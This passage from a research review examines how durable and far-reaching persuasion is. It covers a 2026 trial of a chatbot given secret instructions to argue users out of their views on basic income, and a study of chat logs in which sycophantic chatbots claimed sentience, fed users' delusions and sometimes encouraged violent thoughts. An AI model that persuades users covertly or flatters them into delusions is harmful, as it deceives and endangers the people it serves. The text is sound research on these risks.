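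This run-in was meant to build familiarity and trust, which might make people easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues cite several works for this possibility, including a 2026 study by Canfer Akbulut and colleagues of how personalising language models affects people over time. Average trust in the platform rose during the four weeks, but only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income. The other two groups, of 632 and 1,106 people, used the same chatbot without those instructions. The researchers assigned the group of 632 to have one conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone else who took the survey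 chatted about autumn. About 81% of each group took the survey. The researchers paid all participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to add one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where the user had already brought up something like jobs, taxes or automation. If a reply ended with a paragraph on basic income that seemed forced, a second AI model deleted the paragraph before the user saw it.

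Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change. American politicians rarely discuss it, so most voters don't have settled views, and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. AI companies might also want to promote it, since a nonprofit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

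| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in yes-or-no support (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The covert effect is statistically significant only in a preregistered one-tailed test. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign that one was building.

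### Why the covert effect was so small

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, in all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned the policy to 60% of the covert group. Some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguments, and only 44% of the group ever had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, who had probably used the chatbot more, being in the covert group raised that share by 51 percentage points. The effect among those reached was therefore

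0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD,

or 0.068 before rounding. If the chatbot had made the same brief remarks to everyone, the average effect would have been about twice as large as it was, and still only a fifth of what the open conversation achieved. Limited reach thus explains a factor of about 2 in the tenfold gap, and a factor of about 5 remains. That second factor is uncertain, because the interval for the effect among those reached runs from zero to 0.136 SD. At the top of that interval it would be about 2.6.

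Part of the remaining factor may be fading. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have heard the argument weeks before the survey. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people who had given the chatbot an opening to discuss basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among those of them whom the argument had reached, the effect was 0.14 SD. When they extended the period to seven days, it was 0.087 SD. Using the 24-hour figure, the gap divides roughly like this:

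| | Effect (SD) | Times smaller than the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation, measured at once | 0.36 | — |
| Covert argument, people reached, opening within 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| Covert argument, everyone reached | 0.068 | 2.1 |
| Covert argument, everyone assigned | 0.034 | 2.0 |

The middle step is the least certain, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data and because people who talk about the economy the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. But both groups had the same average number of openings, so the instructions don't seem to have changed who raised such subjects.

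The rest of the gap probably comes from the message itself. The sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in the open one. The AI models could persuade people on this subject. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation moved people by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the platform's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could choose.

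Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. During the run-in, the researchers paid people to discuss social media's effects on mental health with the chatbot, which had secret instructions to defend those effects with some users and give a balanced account to others. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD relative to the balanced one, so a hidden instruction can have a moderate effect when people spend a whole conversation on the topic. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, indistinguishable from zero, about nine weeks after the instructions ended. This decline also makes it more plausible that fading partly explains the main trial's result.

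### More openings and stronger views

If brief remarks add up, people who hear more of them should move further. To test this, Velez and colleagues replayed each person's earlier conversations under the secret instructions and counted how often the chatbot would have argued about basic income. The third of people with the most predicted arguments later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded.

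This is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help. The covert group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations and moved by 0.034 SD. If each conversation adds equally, the extra 1.1 conversations in the top third should have added only about 0.03 SD, which the trial was too imprecise to detect. Nobody had anywhere near enough conversations to test whether months of frequent covert argument would do more.

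Participants averaged about 18 conversations with a possible opening to bring up basic income during the eight weeks, and the chatbot mentioned it in only 11% of them. Its reach was therefore limited by its restrained instructions as well as by what people wanted to talk about. A company that used every opening could have reached many more people, but at a greater risk of being noticed.

The covert effect didn't depend on how far someone's view was from the middle of the scale. The open conversation may have moved people with more extreme views less, but that pattern was not reliable once the researchers excluded people who had started neutral. Neither result is much evidence about strongly held beliefs, because few people have firm views on this issue and distance from the middle is a poor measure of how strongly someone holds a belief.

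Supporters of basic income moved more than opponents after the open conversation (0.42 SD versus 0.22), but less under covert persuasion (0.022 versus 0.057). This is probably because arguments against the policy were harder to work into the covert conversations than arguments in favour. The chatbot often conceded the policy's benefits before expressing any doubt. How easily an argument fits into ordinary conversation may therefore matter as much as how open the audience is to it.

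Velez and colleagues say their trial probably made persuasion easier than usual, since politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed ideas similar to basic income, and they paid participants to keep talking and steered them towards economics. The researchers would expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue. A determined company could get a larger effect by training a model to persuade, giving it pushier instructions or feeding it biased sources. Participants' short experience with the chatbot, only a month, and a consent form saying they might encounter persuasive information may also have reduced the effect. The researchers cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small, which means the trial can't show how long the open conversation's much larger effect lasted.

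### Suspicion and lost trust

Even this restrained chatbot aroused some suspicion. In the final survey, the covert group agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and that it felt biased (0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it (0.13 points) or keep using it (0.14 points). About half of the covert group had never heard the argument, so the differences may have been twice as large among those who had. The researchers asked these questions only once, so they couldn't tell whether suspicion grew over the eight weeks.

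Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion could drive customers away, but participants' behavior supports this less than their statements do. The covert group trusted the platform as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, although the weekly payments would have kept many dissatisfied users from leaving.

Arguing harder would probably have lost more goodwill. Compared with the control group's ratings of its chat about autumn, people rated the open chatbot 1.28 SD more biased and the covert persuader 0.12 SD more biased. The researchers also generated new replies to 437 real opening messages under the open instructions and scored them with an AI model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 SD higher. A company that made its chatbot more persuasive would therefore make it less pleasant to use, unless it found a way to hide a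 longer argument.

Suspicion of partisan bias also makes a chatbot less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic claim they believed but most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Among those who received no warning, 34% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those strongly warned that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The warned group wrote more and argued back more, as theories of motivated reasoning predict.

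The warning also made people less willing to let an AI challenge their political and economic opinions again, by 0.20 SD. For a company with political aims, that may be a larger loss than the drop in persuasion. If suspicion cut the open conversation's effect by 28%, as the strong warning did here, 0.26 SD would remain, nearly eight times the covert effect. But the chatbot can't persuade people who stop talking to it about politics. Training may add to the resistance. Orchinik and Rand found that a short lesson in AI literacy helps protect people against AI political persuasion, although it can only help the people it reaches.

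### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot has the best chance to persuade when users bring up politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Only 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for.

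On the trial's platform, 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms, although its users were more politically engaged than the average voter. Issues on which many people hold strong views came up even less. About 0.3% of conversations were about immigration and 0.04% about abortion, compared with 4.5% about everyday money and work. A chatbot would therefore rarely have a natural opening to argue about abortion with most users.

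These are shares of conversations, not people, so they make political use look rarer than it is. At Anthropic's rates, someone who has ten conversations a week, the number the trial paid for, would have four or five about politics or policy in eight weeks, but would discuss an election only about once every five months. Use is surely uneven, with some people discussing politics daily and many never. Those who discuss it daily probably follow politics closely, and in Zaller's model such people are the most able to reject an argument they dislike.

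Political use rises sharply around elections. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity made up under 0.5% of use that year, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the American vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* also reports that users preferred information to recommendations, and quotes a *New York Times* report of voters photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them out.

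People were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures, where voters often know little and have no party label to guide them. Voters would therefore be most receptive to a biased chatbot where their beliefs are weakest, and it could change the result of a judicial race without changing any strongly held beliefs. The eight-week trial doesn't cover this case, because its chatbot had to raise its argument in conversations about something else, while these voters ask for advice and may act on it within the hour.

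### Looking for AI persuasion in the world

Tadepalli looked for AI's influence on politics after the 2026 midterms and found none, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can out-argue the best human persuaders. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

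This is a poor test of what the survey experiments measured. Political advertisements have very small effects, whether or not they are made with AI. Polls also miss for many reasons, and nobody could detect a half-point swing towards one party within a four-point error in the other direction.

Campaign texting is closer to those experiments, because the chatbots hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns load a model with approved material and let it text thousands of voters a day, sometimes to change their minds. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot changed the vote of one in ten people who replied, which would be a remarkable success, it would change only 0.17% of the targeted votes, or about one in 600. That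 is close to Kalla and Broockman's best guess that ordinary campaign contact before a general election persuades one in 800 voters.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. An AI conversation costs far less than a canvasser's time, but campaigns still have to pay to get voters into the conversation, which limits the saving.

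Tadepalli also points to covert propaganda from abroad. OpenAI's first report on groups using its models for this, published in 2024, covered five operations. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and the more successful ones may be harder to catch. The models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

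The best reply to both writers is that this kind of influence would be hard to detect even if it existed. Even with random assignment and 2,566 people in the final survey, Velez and colleagues could only just detect the covert effect on attitudes, and could not distinguish the one-point change in yes-or-no support from zero. Outside a trial there is no control group, so a one-point change could decide a close election without anyone being able to show that a chatbot had caused it. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* adds that attempts that appear to fail can still create doubt, or influence vulnerable people whom the researchers never tested.

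This reply works only for claims about small effects. If chatbots were moving whole electorates by the 10 or 20 points seen in survey experiments, ordinary polls would have detected it. The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that large-scale persuasion has happened so far, but little reason to doubt shifts of a point or less.

It also covers only some kinds of influence. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out AI that controls what a platform recommends. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include building relationships and capturing attention. Linch agrees that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals in the real world, but considers its current ability "surprisingly difficult to know".

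Even covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could repeatedly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers become more political. This would make it fairly easy to catch a chatbot that pushed all its users in one direction, but an auditor with a new account could easily miss one that argued only with selected users, as the chatbot in the trial did by choosing its side based on each person's earlier view.

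## Long exposure, institutions and extreme individual cases

Eight weeks is long for a persuasion trial, but schools, professions and religious groups can influence people for years. Researchers can rarely assign people to such long exposure, so most of the evidence comes from natural experiments, in which a government or an organisation exposed some people and not others for reasons that had little to do with their existing beliefs. The only evidence on the most extreme changes comes from case records, which have no comparison group.

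### An economics course for judges

The best evidence that an elite audience can change its behaviour for years comes from a course for American judges. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) studies the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. The legal scholar Henry Manne founded it to teach law and economics, which evaluates legal rules by their costs, benefits and the incentives they create. Businesses and conservative foundations helped fund it. Judges spent two or three weeks at a beachside hotel, in classes that sometimes ran from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

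Judges appointed by both parties attended and praised the course. Robert Carter, a district judge who considered himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had led him to weigh what a social good costs against what it achieves.

Even before the course, judges who attended wrote and voted differently from those who never did, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Ash and colleagues instead measured how each judge changed after the course and compared this with changes in colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Courts assign most cases at random, so these judges should have had similar cases. The timing of attendance was also partly luck, because from 1977 to the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted whoever applied first.

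The researchers scored how close the vocabulary in appeal judges' opinions was to economic terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". They also recorded votes against labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency, and prison sentences in the lower (district) courts. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors, and "points" are percentage points.

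| Outcome | Effect in the first years after the course | Effect over all available years |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language | 0.36 SD (0.10 to 0.61) | 0.03 SD (−0.16 to 0.21) |
| Votes against the agencies | 16 points (3 to 29) | 17 points (8 to 27) |
| Conservative votes in economic cases | 30 points (5 to 56) | 5 points (−9 to 19) |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | 6 points (1 to 12) | — |

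The effect on language may have faded because other judges caught up, not because the trained judges forgot what they had learned. Their colleagues were picking up the same ideas from law schools, clerks and journals, and many later took the course themselves. In data up to 1986, when the ideas were newer, the effect was nearly half a standard deviation over both periods. Once the comparison judges have taken the course too, no untrained judges are left for comparison, and Ash and colleagues accept that their design captures only short-run effects. The 17-point estimate for regulatory votes therefore suggests a lasting change but does not establish one.

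The course may not have caused the whole effect. In the three years before they attended, judges were already increasingly voting against the agencies, so some may have signed up because their views were changing. This earlier trend disappears when the researchers adjust for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, or allow each judge a separate time trend, and the effect of the course remains. But the effect does not hold when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The size of the effect is also less believable than its direction, because 87% of votes across the dataset went against the agencies, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points.

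The 30-point rise in conservative votes rests on a small hand-coded sample. In a 2022 version of the study, Ash and colleagues reported that the course made judges more lenient in antitrust cases. In the later version, they describe those results as mixed, and the main analysis includes only about 100 cases.

The sentencing result is interesting because the course hardly covered criminal law, and economic reasoning could favour either harsher sentences (to deter crime) or lighter ones (because prison is expensive). The rise was 8 points for non-drug crimes and 5 for drug crimes. The researchers connect this gap to lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, but a gap of that size could easily be chance.

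The effect also can't be credited entirely to two weeks of lectures, because the organisers kept sending judges material and inviting them to events, and some judges took advanced courses. This was much more exposure than the single briefings in the lobbying trials provided, and it came from respected academics who were teaching a general method instead of asking for a vote.

Judges could adopt that method without giving up a conviction. One appeals judge said it gave him a principled basis for deciding close cases, where a judge's existing views are least decisive. Attendance had no clear effect on votes outside economic cases. It made judges more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, but only if a Republican president had appointed them. So the course seems to have persuaded judges with many different political views about regulation, while strengthening the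 political attachments of some who already leaned conservative.

The study shows that a long, credible course can have a large average effect on an elite audience. It can't show where the effect would level off, because everyone took much the same course. It also provides no evidence on how judges who never wanted to attend would have responded.

### Schooling

School lasts longer than any course and begins before most political beliefs are firm. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied a reform of high-school politics lessons that the Chinese government openly intended to shape students' views. Provinces introduced the new textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010. Two students from the same province who started high school a year apart could therefore study entirely different textbooks for three years.

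The researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University in 2013, up to four years after they had left school. They compared how views changed between year groups in provinces that had just switched textbooks with how they changed in provinces that had not. Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets, by about 0.1 to 0.2 SD. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, which suggests that the content of the lessons mattered, rather than a general rise in trust. The government also wanted to strengthen national identity and concern for the environment, but the study found no significant effect on either, and concern for the environment, if anything, fell.

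Three years of lessons thus had a smaller measured effect than one open conversation with a chatbot about basic income (0.36 SD), but the comparison favors the chatbot. Its effect was measured within minutes of the conversation, and that of the lessons months or years after they ended. The comparison group also took three years of politics lessons approved by the same government, so the study measures the difference between two textbooks, which could be small even if political education as a whole has a large effect. The students could also read other views online, and Peking University students are hardly typical of China.

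Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for the effects of a far more extreme education after a far longer time. Under the Nazis, the whole school curriculum taught racial ideology, and children had to join the Hitler Youth. The researchers used surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They counted people as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale to all three of the questions on whether Jews have too much influence, are partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploit their status as victims.

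About 3.6% of people born outside the 1930s met this definition. Among those born in the 1930s, the share was 5.8 percentage points higher after adjusting for education and other characteristics. Their average answer across all seven questions was 0.35 points more antisemitic. By then, these people had lived for at least half a century in a Germany that no longer taught such ideas.

Voigtländer and Voth also tried to separate persuasion from reinforcement. Between 1890 and 1912, long before the Nazis, parties with an exclusively antisemitic programme ran in German elections. The researchers used their vote shares to measure how much prejudice each district already had. Their estimates imply roughly the following:

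extra committed antisemites among those born in the 1930s = 4.3 points + 0.4 points for each 1% of the vote that antisemitic parties had won

Being born in the 1930s added about 4 points in districts where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points where they had won 10%. By these figures, the regime created some prejudice even where there had been little sign of it, and roughly twice as much where it could build on an existing tradition. But the election results cover whole districts, so a child in a district with no antisemitic votes could still have had antisemitic parents.

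Local differences in radio ownership, cinema seats and Nazi party membership did not predict the effect. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations mattered most, but they can't test this directly because both existed everywhere. Comparing birth years also can't separate schooling from everything else that happened to these children, including bombing, defeat and the loss of parents. The youngest were only six when the war ended.

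Most of these children had no settled view for the regime to overturn, so the study is better evidence about forming strong beliefs than about changing them. It does suggest that beliefs acquired early can survive decades of opposing messages. The share of people who became extreme was also limited, since around nine in ten of those born in the 1930s did not count as committed antisemites when surveyed.

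### Uncensored news in China

Students read the Chinese textbooks under a system of censorship. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when people can get around it. They ran a randomised field experiment with about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, giving some of them 18 months of free access to software that bypasses China's internet blocks.

Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of students activated the software, whereas 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated the account. Fewer than 5% of active users of the software regularly read foreign news.

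Chen and Yang also spent four months encouraging some of the students to read foreign news. For the first two months they sent newsletters about foreign news sites, which made little difference to what students read. For the next two months they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to a quiz whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students began to read the site and kept reading after the payments stopped. Students given both access and encouragement, including those who never activated the software, read it for an average of 3.4 minutes a week more than students given access alone.

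That adds up to only about three hours over a year, though the students also spent more time on Wikipedia. At the end of the experiment, about 13 months after the last quiz, they differed substantially from students who had not been exposed to foreign news:

- trust in the central government was 1.58 points lower on a 0–10 scale;
- their forecast of China's economic growth was 0.9 percentage points lower;
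- the share planning to apply to graduate schools abroad was 13.5 percentage points higher, from a base of 21.1%.

They were no more likely to report taking part in protests. As with the conspiracy believers who talked to chatbots, their beliefs changed greatly without a comparable change in public action.

This looks much more like persuasion than reinforcement, because students who had been more favourable to the government moved further. Some of that may be because they had more room to move down the scale. Chen and Yang did not group students by how certain they were or how much they cared about politics, so the result doesn't show how the firmest supporters responded.

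Chen and Yang also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people who don't yet hold a view whom the exposure brings round to it. The median across their outcomes was 45%, for students whom the treatment turned into active users of the software. Ash and colleagues did a similar calculation for the judges, using their smallest estimate, a 5-point rise in conservative votes in economic cases. Before the course 46% of votes were conservative, so the rate is

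5 ÷ (100 − 46) ≈ 9%.

The two rates probably differ largely because the students encountered more new information than the judges did. The students read about events that domestic media had kept from them, whereas judges hear both sides' arguments about regulation as part of their job. The 9% rate is also very uncertain, because the 5-point estimate behind it is not distinguishable from zero.

In this experiment, as in the eight-week trial of covert AI persuasion, people's habits limited reach more than any technical barrier did. A small payment increased reach for more than a year. We can't tell how long the new attitudes would have lasted without more reading, because the final survey took place just after the free subscription ended. Nearly a quarter of the encouraged students then paid to continue.

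### High-control groups

The judges and students kept most of their former lives and views. High-control groups, often called cults, regulate members' time, relationships and sources of information, and some members give up nearly all their former beliefs. Much of the evidence comes from former members, whose memories may have changed along with their beliefs, and from a few sociologists who watched recruitment as it happened.

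The sociologist Eileen Barker followed people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops in Britain at the end of the 1970s. The great majority never joined, and many who joined left within a few years. This counts against the idea that such groups can convert almost anyone they isolate for long enough. People chose to attend, and some were probably already looking for a religious community, so it's unclear how much the group changed those who stayed and how much it merely attracted them.

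Isolation may matter more for keeping beliefs than for creating them. A group member who hears only from other members receives few opposing messages, so in Zaller's terms there is little for them to accept or reject. Ordinary persuaders can't control their audience in this way. Assigning people to such isolation for an experiment would be unethical. The available case histories can show that very large changes happen, but not how often the same treatment would produce them in other people.

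### Delusions in long chatbot conversations

Since 2025, journalists and clinicians have described people whose delusions grew during weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. A widely used psychiatric manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence, which makes them an extreme kind of strongly held belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the conversations of 19 such users.

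One user moved from talking about drugs and supposed discoveries in physics to trying to found a church, and wrote at length as a prophet. Another came to believe that the AI was sentient and that its developer was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers used an AI model to label each message for 28 behaviours. The model agreed with human labellers nearly as well as the labellers agreed with one another. That agreement was only moderate, so the counts are approximate. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages contained sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

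These chatbots did roughly the opposite of what the chatbots in the conspiracy trials did. They usually agreed with what the user already suspected, so the process looks more like reinforcement than persuasion. But reinforcement can take someone a long way from where they began. A chatbot that would praise an idea whether or not it was right provides no evidence for it, so its praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't move anyone. Suppose instead that a user starts out 5% sure of having made a great discovery and treats each encouraging reply as fresh evidence with a ratio of just 1.2. After 30 replies, the odds have risen from 1 to 19 to about 12 to 1:

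1/19 × 1.2³⁰ ≈ 12.5, or a belief of about 93%.

No single reply would have looked remarkable in an experiment. The calculation is only an illustration, because nobody measured these users' beliefs as they changed, but it shows how agreement over many replies could move a person further than one strong argument does.

The logs can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. Some of these users might have become ill anyway and brought their symptoms to the chatbot. As early as 1919, long before computers, psychiatrists described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations, but Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

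The sample cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are, because many participants came from a support group or had appeared in news stories, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. They also cite a case study of one patient and a review of a large set of psychiatric notes, in which Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Exposure is widespread. In surveys that Moore and colleagues cite, 16% of American adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. Dividing the known cases by the number of users would greatly underestimate the rate, because most cases never reach a researcher.

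*DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals. It tested them on 677 conversation histories based on the transcripts of 18 people who reported such spirals. The test measures what chatbots write, so it can show that the risk remains, but not how many users would come to believe them.

### Rare changes that averages hide

If one person in 1,000 moved by 80 points on a 0–100 scale after months with a chatbot, and nobody else moved, the average effect would be 0.08 points. The debater follow-up, one of the more precise long-term estimates, had a margin of error of about 1.5 points for AI's effect, nearly 20 times that average. A small average is therefore good evidence against large changes in most people, but almost no evidence against large changes in a few.

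In the German surveys, the difference in average answers seems to understate the increase in extreme antisemitism. That difference, 0.35 points, is about 0.3 SD. If answers followed a bell curve and everyone had shifted by that amount, the share of committed antisemites would have risen from 3.6% to roughly 7%. It was about 9%. The calculation is rough because the two measures use different sets of questions, but it suggests that Nazi schooling did more than move everyone slightly in the same direction.

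Researchers can count extreme cases only in a study large enough to include some. If none of *n* participants has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, by a standard statistical rule. The largest of the British AI trials had 76,977 participants. Even if researchers had checked all of them for delusions and found none, the rate could still have been as high as about one in 26,000, or nearly 4,000 people in a service with 100 million users. The trial participants also talked to the AI for only minutes, while the users in the chat logs had often exchanged thousands of messages.

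## How persuasion tests should measure lasting change

Most trials of AI persuasion ask for people's views within minutes of the conversation. To learn how much of a change lasts, researchers have to ask again later and calculate retention:

retention = effect at follow-up ÷ immediate effect in the same people

The immediate and later effects are both differences from a control group. They have to be calculated from the same participants because those who answer a later survey may have responded differently from the start. If everyone who found the chatbot irritating skips the later survey, dividing the remaining participants' later effect by the whole group's immediate effect makes persuasion look more durable than it was.

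The table lists follow-ups from earlier sections in order of delay. Effects marked "about" are calculated from the share of the initial effect that researchers said had lasted. Deep canvassing is missing because its researchers never measured the immediate effect.

| What people saw or discussed | Delay | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising for Rick Perry | 1 week | 5.4 points | −0.2 points | none |
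| Chatbot on transgender rights: willingness to act | 1 week | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD | 17% |
| Same chatbot: warmth | 1 week | 3.9 points | 1.7 points | 44% |
| Same chatbot: attitudes | 1 week | 0.088 SD | 0.087 SD | 99% |
| Op-eds, general public | 10 days | 0.5–0.6 SD | about 0.3 SD | about 50% |
| Chatbot defending social media | 3 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.10 SD | 60% |
| GPT-4o on British policies | 1 month | about 10 points | about 4 points | 36–42% |
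| Chatbots on US presidential candidates | over 1 month | nearly 4 points | about 1 point | about a third |
| Chatbot on conspiracy theories | 2 months | 16.8 points | about 17 points | about 100% |
| Chatbot defending social media | 9 weeks | 0.17 SD | 0.03 SD | 18% |
| AI in the debater trials | 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders in the debater trials | 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

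Retention doesn't depend on delay alone. After one week, the conversations about transgender rights had very different retention for each of three outcomes, so it makes little sense to give a persuader a single retention figure. The conspiracy trial is the outlier, since its retention would be 76% even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their old belief.

Many of these percentages are also much less precise than they look. Dividing the interval for AI's effect after ten months (0.4 to 3.3 points) by 12.9 gives retention of 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' retention could be as high as 26% too, so the trials don't establish that AI's effects last longer.

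The same problem affects studies that report no decay. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) had a chatbot ask people questions about the limits of their own knowledge. The conversation raised intellectual humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and two weeks later the effect was the same size (a reported retention of 1.02). But the interval for the change between the two surveys is about 0.09 points either way, so as much as half of the effect could have faded. Humility is also an easier case than a political belief, because nobody was arguing against it during those two weeks.

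In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued with 53 young adults about scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. On an index of how far people moved in the chatbot's direction, these scenarios scored 0.107 higher than neutral ones immediately afterward and 0.128 higher two weeks later, a retention of about 120%. The increase is more likely due to chance than to a growing effect, because only 47 people returned and the later difference was barely distinguishable from zero.

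### The shape of the decay

The simplest model of fading assumes a constant half-life, the time in which an effect falls by half:

effect after *t* months = immediate effect × 0.5^(*t* ÷ half-life)

If an effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months at a constant proportional rate, its half-life would be 3.6 months, and 83% of it would remain after one month. In the 2025 British trials, which also used conversations about policy, only about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

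Extrapolating from the one-month figure at a constant rate of decay is no more accurate. If 39% of the effect remains after a month, its half-life is about three weeks, and only a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that nearly two points remained. A fast drop followed by a slow decline fits both results better. The op-ed trial showed the same pattern, with about half the effect gone after ten days and little more gone after thirty.

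One curve of this kind treats 55% of the effect as fading with a half-life of four days and 45% with a half-life of six months. It predicts that 53% remains after ten days, 40% after a month and 14% after ten months. These predictions match the trial results, but that is weak evidence for the curve, since its parameters were chosen to fit those results and the trials used different messages and participants. Those differences, rather than two rates of fading, might explain the mismatch between the one-month and ten-month results. The effect of the chatbot that defended social media fits a constant half-life quite well. After three weeks 60% of it remained, which implies 22% after nine weeks. Velez and colleagues found 18%, although the effect at nine weeks was too small to distinguish from zero.

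An immediate measurement and one follow-up can't show whether a persuasion effect fades at a constant rate, because if the effect shrinks, some constant half-life always fits both measurements. Tests need at least two follow-ups, ideally one soon after the conversation, when the effect fades fastest, and one after several months, when only the slowly fading part is left.

The shape of the decay curve matters most when persuasion is repeated. If someone has one conversation a month, each adding 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives each month, the total just after a conversation levels off at 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points. With the two-part curve, which also retains 40% of a single conversation's effect after one month, the total approaches 60 points because the slow part keeps accumulating. Neither total is a forecast, since a twelfth conversation would surely add less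 than the first. But researchers who don't know how the effect decays in the long run can't tell whether monthly conversations would soon stop raising the total.

If part of the average change fades slowly, everyone may have kept a little of their change, or a few people may have kept all of it while the rest returned to their old view. To look for individual change, Mahjabin and Baten calculated that a person's score on their questionnaire had to change by at least 0.78 points before measurement error became an unlikely explanation. In the first survey after the conversation, 14.5% of the people who had the reflective conversation had gained at least that much, compared with 4.5% of the control group. Researchers could repeat this comparison months later to see whether a small average change comes from a few people who kept a large one. They would still need the control group, since some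 people would reach the threshold by chance.

### How many people a follow-up needs

Small effects require far larger samples than big ones. For a trial with two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

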